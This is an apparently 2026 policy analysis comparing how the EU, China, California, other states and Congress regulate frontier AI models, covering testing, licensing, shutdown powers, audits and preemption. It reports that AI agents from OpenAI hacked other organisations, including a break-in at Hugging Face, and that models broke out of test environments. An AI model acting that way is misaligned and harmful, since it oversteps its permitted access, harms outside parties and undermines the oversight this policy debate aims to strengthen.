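Under the AI Act, a developer can launch a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its report, though officials can object later. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The company first decides for itself whether to launch and risks a penalty if it gets that wrong, whereas a licensing law would have officials decide before launch.

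The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Officials normally begin with a request for information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. This process is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, and it includes the moderate penalties that American officials lack.

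The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €6 million.

For a large company, even the maximum fine equals about 11 days of turnover. A developer that expected to lose more than that from a month's delay might risk the fine. An order to take the model off the European market would be much harder to ignore, so the power to issue one probably matters more to the largest companies.

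### Four months of European enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. In some, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already in use. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

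By October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. If these are the same companies, developers that had ignored a friendlier approach responded to the requests. This is the best evidence so far that the Act achieves something voluntary cooperation did not, although nobody outside the Commission knows how good the answers were.

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents attacked other organisations. It did so because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which cases had happened in Europe.

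ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained the second round of questions to journalists in Lisbon. Both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company can't report an accident it hasn't noticed, so the questions about monitoring may prove more useful than the incident reports.

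Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. It generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her position is stronger for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that this model also took part in the break-in. If courts accept the narrower interpretation, the Act, like American pre-release testing, will not cover models that companies use only internally.

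Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so officials may have to treat two models from the same company differently.

By 4 December the Commission had announced no fines, restrictions on models or formal investigations of developers under these rules. Virkkunen said that investigations were possible but that information requests always come first. Four months is too short to call the powers a failure, and a company may behave better because it expects officials to use them. But nobody yet knows whether the Commission would keep a popular American model off the market, or how long it would take to decide.

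It is also unclear whether the AI Office could test several models at once. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission, but they also support research and encourage businesses to use AI. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can draw on a panel of 60 outside experts. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff who do little besides testing, and it still could not test the final version of GPT-5.5. The AI Office can demand access that UK AISI cannot, but it would need similar expertise to use that access well.

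### China requires approval before launch

China has the clearest working example of prior approval. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots.

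A company cannot properly launch such a service until the regulator accepts its filing. The company first tests the service itself or hires an assessor to do so. It then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, with information about its training data and safeguards. Provincial officials run their own checks before passing the application to Beijing.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024, explains what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is political and covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.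 A national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025.

Unlike most Western rules for frontier models, the document sets numerical pass marks:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

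The last test prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything political. It includes ordinary questions about China's history, culture and system of government, which the model has to answer acceptably. The pass marks are not very strict, however, since a service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions.

The regulator reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures exclude many smaller applications that use an approved model and only have to register locally. The regulator publishes the names of the services it approved but not those it rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it refuses or how many companies give up.

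After launch, Chinese officials can inspect an AI service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If the company breaks the rules, officials can issue a warning, order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. Other laws on data and cybersecurity provide further penalties.

The system controls who may launch. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the public until 31 August, after it received approval. The hundreds of approvals since then count against the claim that requiring prior approval must stop an AI industry from growing. They are weaker evidence about the drawbacks of approval, because nobody knows how many services companies delayed or abandoned, or how much more useful the approved ones would be with less censorship.

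There is much less evidence that the system reduces the dangers that CAISI and UK AISI test for. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malicious software or help make weapons, but the 31 risks covered by the required tests do not include these dangers. Asking a chatbot a thousand questions, as the required tests do, is also far easier than testing whether it can take over a company's network.

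The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can use a powerful model daily before anyone has to file. Prior approval also did not keep Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, which helped with cyberattacks in the American and British tests. China's experience shows that a government can run prior approval for hundreds of services, but a system aimed at frontier risks would need different and much harder tests.

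### California makes developers keep their own promises

American states have mostly avoided deciding which models are safe. California's law matters most because so many developers are based there, including 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

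SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains that most of its important duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. With each new model, they must publish a report of their risk assessment results. They must also send assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services and protect employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

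The law also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. A company can still change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly, but would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, as it did in February.

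The weakness of this approach is that developers write their own commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model high-risk for cybersecurity, and its framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for such models. OpenAI replied that the group had misunderstood the framework, which it said required the safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

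California does not seem to have announced a decision on the complaint. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a duty when the company bound by it also chose its wording. A regulator that wrote its own minimum standards would still have to interpret them, but it would know what it intended them to mean.

### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the requirement as limited to deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. This threshold is much higher than Jacobs suggested in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, which included autonomous cyberattacks and deceptive behaviour by a model among the incidents.

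The law's definitions explain the difference. An autonomous cyberattack counts as catastrophic only if it causes very large harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in met neither definition. It did not trigger the law's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to a Politico report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

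*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy: companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. By that standard, the law failed seriously in its first year, because the public learned of the year's most informative accident through Hugging Face, which noticed it, and OpenAI, which later took responsibility. The law may have revealed other problems to officials, but the state has not published a count of the incident reports it has received.

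Supporters of this approach can reply that a law should begin with disclosure because legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Hugging Face case is consistent with that view, because California can lower the threshold without redesigning the law. But it also shows that a disclosure law depends heavily on guessing correctly which events will matter.

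### What the attorney general could do instead

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older legal grounds than SB 53, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta described the break-in as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had cooperated with his office and that every major laboratory had found similar problems.

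Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The court might count many more violations, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the money.

The suit is good evidence that existing law can deal with AI accidents. It could end in a binding order on internal testing, which neither CAISI nor SB 53 can impose. However, Bonta filed it about four months after the break-in, and a judge might take years to decide it.

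California's lawsuit against OpenAI also shows the limits of a power to demand information. Bonta's office had issued subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to provide evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is one side's account, and a court has not settled the dispute. If it is accurate, officials with legal powers may know little more than officials without them until a judge forces the company to comply.

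### New York, Illinois and independent auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has gone further on independent checks. Its SB 315 is the first American law to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Annual audits will begin in 2028. They could show whether a company follows its published framework, but a yearly audit will miss many releases, and developers may launch several generations of models before the first one. Neither state's law has produced results yet, and Congress could override both before either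 does.

In September California adopted two laws on independent AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for approving independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to commission audits.

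Auditors need this kind of supervision because they depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories in order to be rehired, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Compulsory audits alone would not remove that pressure, because companies could still choose the auditors they found easiest to work with.

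### California considers a power to stop a model

The summer's incidents led Newsom to reconsider ideas he had rejected. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop similar proposals. The proposals he announced on 18 November include state safety standards for all AI developers and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

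The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or skill. It might also assign auditors to companies, which would deal with the problem Saurous described. Developers would have 48 hours to report critical incidents, which would be defined more broadly. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

The most far-reaching proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a company could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

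A California shutdown order would clearly improve on the way Washington withdrew Fable 5, because officials would have to show evidence under a law written for the purpose. But the order couldn't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and the state would need experts who could judge quickly whether a threat was real.

California has no such power yet, and the proposals will not bind anyone unless the legislature passes them. On 4 September the politicians mainly responsible for the existing California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside checks, because they thought the technology was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They insisted that the pact should not replace legislation. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, but Newsom leaves office in January, so his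 successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto any shutdown bill.

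## The case for and against a federal regulator or licence

Members of Congress have drafted some bills that would extend some of California's ideas to the whole country and others that would stop California from using them. By 4 December 2026, none of the bills on frontier AI had become law, and most of the leading versions were only weeks old.

### Five proposals

Gottheimer introduced his bill for NSA reviews, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. It is now before the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence, according to MeriTalk.

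Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only full licensing proposal among the five. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and the original is before the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. In early December, Obernolte was still talking to her but had not formally signed on to the new version.

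Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. They were still asking experts for comment and had not introduced the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.

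Anthropic wrote the fifth proposal and circulated it privately among legislators. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that it hasn't passed by then dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

In the table, "unclear" marks points that the sponsors' summaries and press accounts leave open.

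| Proposal | Who tests | When | Who may block | Standard | Appeal | State law | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Before release and after major changes | NSA, through recommendations | Serious cyber threats; help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Unclear | Unclear | After Commerce writes regulations |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | New regulator in Commerce | Unclear | Unclear | Stronger state laws survive | Unclear |
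| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Repeatedly | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | Unclear | Stronger state laws survive (revised version) | Main duties after a year (July version) |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Before internal use or release | Commerce secretary | Federal safety standards | Sponsors promise due process | Stronger state laws survive | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
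| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Periodically | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A judge decides before any block | Overrides state frontier safety laws | Unclear |

The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but it would not be very independent. In the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce secretary appoints the under secretary who runs the system. The secretary, who can now reorganize CAISI, could therefore choose the head of its successor, though the law would set that person's duties and deadlines.

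The July text also shows how hard it is to write a standard. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 4%. Weighing benefits is sensible, since a model that helps to cure diseases may be worth some risk. But the test rewards developers for predicting large benefits, and nobody knows how to measure the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

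The SAFE AI Act goes further than the others because it covers research as well as release. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

### One finding, three outcomes

Suppose a developer gives testers a new model 30 days before its planned launch. Twenty days later, the testers find that it takes over a well-defended company network in 8 of 10 runs, and that a simple jailbreak makes the public version do the same. The developer thinks the testers have exaggerated the danger and wants to launch on schedule.

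Under the June order, officials can ask the developer to wait. If it refuses, it can give the model to its partners on day 30 and to the public at any time. Officials could then use export controls, as they did with Fable 5, but a court might not uphold them.

Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer would have had to submit the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA could recommend that the developer close the jailbreak and limit who gets the model. The developer would generally have to carry out these recommendations before deployment, which would probably delay the launch. The NSA could also extend its review to day 60, but if it still hadn't finished by then, the developer could release the model even if the most important test had not been completed.

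Anthropic's draft bill would have an outside evaluator assess the model. The developer could pay for the assessment as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The evaluator would have to decide whether the finding amounted to a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model would cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. Breaking into one company's network might not meet that threshold. If the finding did meet it, the evaluator would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

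Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. Commerce would need a detailed case of its own. If preparing one took two weeks, the model would already be on sale. Hashim thinks the draft would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. That seems right in practice, although the government's current power rests on a doubtful reading of export law.

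The same people could run the same tests under all three systems, and if the developer had accepted the testers' finding, it would have fixed the jailbreak under any of the three. The systems differ when the developer disagrees. Under the voluntary arrangement, officials then have to persuade the developer. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer has to satisfy the NSA. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce has to persuade a judge.

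### What legal powers would add

Schiff mainly argues that careful companies lose out to careless ones. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he says the profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem" make voluntary safeguards hard to sustain. He likes the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that only legislation can require them everywhere.

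Opponents can answer that equal duties don't require a regulator. Congress could write the duties into a statute and let the Justice Department enforce them. This would work well for simple duties, such as reporting an incident within three days. But a company required to have adequate safeguards would learn what "adequate" meant only when a judge ruled on its case, probably after an accident.

Jacobs stresses the power to act, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other businesses. The government did stop Fable 5 without any new law, but it had to choose between asking the company to cooperate and cutting off every foreign user. The SAFE AI Act would add civil penalties, which are a better response than a ban when a company withholds a test result. Its emergency power would also let officials act against one model without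 having to approve all the others.

Anthropic, which lost two models to a letter that gave no reasons, makes the most forceful case for due process, and its draft reflects that experience. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about officials enforcing rules against it than about whether they can enforce rules against everyone. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but didn't mention the harm from releasing it. Congress could fix that omission with one sentence and keep the judge.

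A licence could also improve due process. Hashim and colleagues suggest that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Officials approved GPT-5.6's early customers one by one, without published criteria or a deadline. A licensing statute could require both of these, along with written reasons for any refusal. Whether a licence would be fairer than the present system would depend largely on such details.

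The last argument is about continuity. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A later president could still appoint a passive director, and a later Congress could still cut the money. But weakening the office would be harder to hide, because legislators could point to duties it had failed to perform.

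### What a regulator would cost

Delay is the most immediate objection. For the imaginary model that earns $10 billion a year, a 60-day hold would cost about $1.6 billion in sales, and customers would go without its benefits during that time. Gottheimer's deadline limits this damage but creates a different problem if the NSA is short of staff.

Suppose six developers submit models on the same day, and the NSA has two teams that each need 28 days per model. The teams finish two models on day 28, two on day 56 and the last two on day 84. The deadline for all six is day 60, so the developers of the last two could release them without a finished review. If the law instead made those developers wait, they would lose 24 more days of sales through no fault of their own. Congress has to decide whether developers must wait when the government is late, but paying for a third team would be better than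 either option, because all six reviews would then finish by day 56.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal plan from OpenAI because its central requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The same criticism applies to most of the bills. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This objection applies particularly to the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills.

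This is a strong objection to setting numerical pass marks now, but a weak one to compulsory access, because voluntary testing depends on the same immature methods and few experts. A law could require developers to hand over models now and leave the standards until testers know how to write good ones.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, points to the danger of capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. A company that asks for regulation, she observes, usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's list included common testing protocols, independent assessment, prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and tests of a model's alignment before deployment. Large companies can afford these measures more easily than smaller rivals, but that doesn't make the duties wrong. Secrecy makes capture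 easier, and because the White House's testing framework is unpublished, nobody outside can tell what the large developers obtained in it.

The July FRONTIER text is meant to protect newcomers by exempting them. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and applies most duties to "large" developers, which over three years have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, need assessments by an independent verification organisation. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in its announcement that this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

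These thresholds would exempt ordinary start-ups. They would also exempt a laboratory that had spent $9 billion on a model and sold nothing, because the rules cover only developers that meet both the revenue and the spending conditions. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a model that OpenAI had no plan to sell, so revenue looks like a poor guide to danger, and spending alone would be a better test.

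Open-weight models are a harder case. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before publication is more valuable than for a closed model. But refusing publication also does more harm, because outside researchers lose the chance to study and adapt the model. The July text treats publishing weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. That is a reasonable compromise for American developers, but it would not affect weights that a Chinese company publishes.

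China is also the administration's main reason for avoiding regulation. Trump regards AI as critical to global competition, according to the Associated Press. Amodei shares part of this worry. In late November he wanted the industry to slow down but rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

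The objection applies much more to some bills than to others. If the government held every finished model for two months, American customers would get each one two months later, a substantial loss when the leading Chinese models are perhaps four to eight months behind. But developers could continue their research in the meantime. The SAFE AI Act could slow the research itself, because it would require tests before internal use and could limit how fast models improve. Its supporters have to argue that a slower American laboratory is safer even if a Chinese one doesn't slow down, or that the two governments can agree on limits.

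Free speech has received less attention. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the free speech question raised by the June draft deserved closer study. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films because it lacked enough safeguards. The Court required the censor to go to court quickly, prove its case and get a prompt ruling.

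Judges have not settled whether publishing a model's weights is speech. If they decided it was, a licensing law that let officials leave an application undecided would be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft would be much easier to defend, because it makes the government go to court first. A rule about a model's ability to break into computers is also easier to defend than one about the opinions it expresses.

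The July FRONTIER text illustrates the worry that rules will age quickly. It lets the under secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so in a few years a model as dangerous as today's best could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the rules. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft, which would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe.

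The usual way to keep rules current is to let a regulator update them, as the SAFE AI Act would. This gives officials more discretion, which worries a company that has been harmed by it before. Regular public consultation and a right of appeal would reduce the risk but slow the updates.

### A floor or a ceiling for the states

Preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws, has divided legislators more than the testing itself. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it. The Institute for Law & AI says Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities. Their June draft would have blocked for three years any state laws on how companies develop models, but not state rules on how people use AI. One target was a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena,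 2026).

In July the two sponsors narrowed this to a ban on "new substantive obligations" about risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan changed course again on 19 November. Her revised bill would displace only state laws that protect people less than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and California gave them 48 hours. Developers would still have to meet California's deadline if the federal law were a floor, but would have 15 days everywhere if it were a ceiling.

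American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that supporters of a federal ceiling, which states couldn't exceed, argue that consistent national standards support innovation better than a patchwork of state rules. A federal floor doesn't give them this consistency, since states can set stricter rules and a company that sells across the country has to follow the strictest. State rules may differ less than supporters fear, because California, New York and Illinois have copied much from each other.

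Opponents reply that a ceiling makes a weak federal law permanent. It could stop ideas such as California's proposals for emergency shutdowns and for a cap on using AI to design its successors, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes. Purser argues that if Congress is going to displace state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Her argument is better because, although uniform rules are worth having, a ceiling without a capable regulator would mean relying on voluntary testing for work that the states are starting to do by law.

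### Between a promise and a licence

Congress could require developers to have their models tested without requiring approval for release. In 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying advanced AI, or pay at least $1 million a day. A developer could apparently still release a model that did badly. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include licences or a new agency, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. The bill also calls for standards based on the test data, according to the text on Congress.wiki.

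This order of events answers the complaint that nobody yet knows how to write the rules. It also removes the most obvious weakness of the present arrangement, which is that developers can refuse a test. But it doesn't help officials who find something alarming in the first year.

The AI Kill Switch Act would instead give the government emergency powers with no routine testing. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Companies would have to be able to shut down their most expensive systems, and the Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

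Yet the bill would probably not have covered the break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the main model was not for sale. The July FRONTIER text is broader here, since it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident and sets no minimum amount of damage.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Legislators who doubt that automated research is close could support the bill, because the tracking would show whether they were right.

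Independent verification organisations would increase the number of qualified testers without adding to the government's payroll, but developers may choose the most lenient ones. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Hashim, predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

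The July FRONTIER text has a better answer. An auditor would need a federal licence and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A lenient auditor would therefore risk its business. The threat of losing a licence only works if officials find out that an approved model was unsafe, so they would still need some testers of their own.

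Liability would let companies make their own decisions but make them pay for mistakes. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would allow lawsuits over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These bills would give a victim like Hugging Face a clearer claim and developers more reason to monitor their own experiments.

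Liability works worst for the largest risks. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, which is an expected cost of $500 million. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so it has reason to count only $100 million of that expected cost. It will then spend too little on safety, even if every victim is sure to win in court.

Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for more of the risk in advance, and insurers could demand good test results before offering cover. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. Few insurers would cover a $500 billion loss. Liability and insurance look most useful for accidents like those of 2026, which are serious but small enough for companies or insurers to pay for. Both would still depend on evidence from testers and incident reports.

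### Who supports what, and the next Congress

Trump still favours what he has called "self-policing". His allies in the Senate have been more open to regulation. In September John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. It would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published a text.

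Other Republicans have gone further in public. Maloy thinks companies should show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes Obernolte, who wrote the July bill, as close to Trump's movement and well aware that it dislikes intervening in business.

Democrats disagree about how far to go. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, think a licence would come too late and allow too much. They want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress has created a federal agency for AI safety.

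OpenAI wants compulsory national rules and supports state laws as a way to get them. Under this approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", states set a common standard that Congress later adopts. Its proposal for alignment tests before deployment leaves open who decides whether a model has passed, which is the hardest question.

Anthropic now proposes giving officials more to do than it did in its October draft. After critics attacked that draft, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the language on state law was "not precise enough". On 30 November Amodei published an outline that calls for government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build a more advanced one. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The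 outline may still be compatible with a judge making the final decision.

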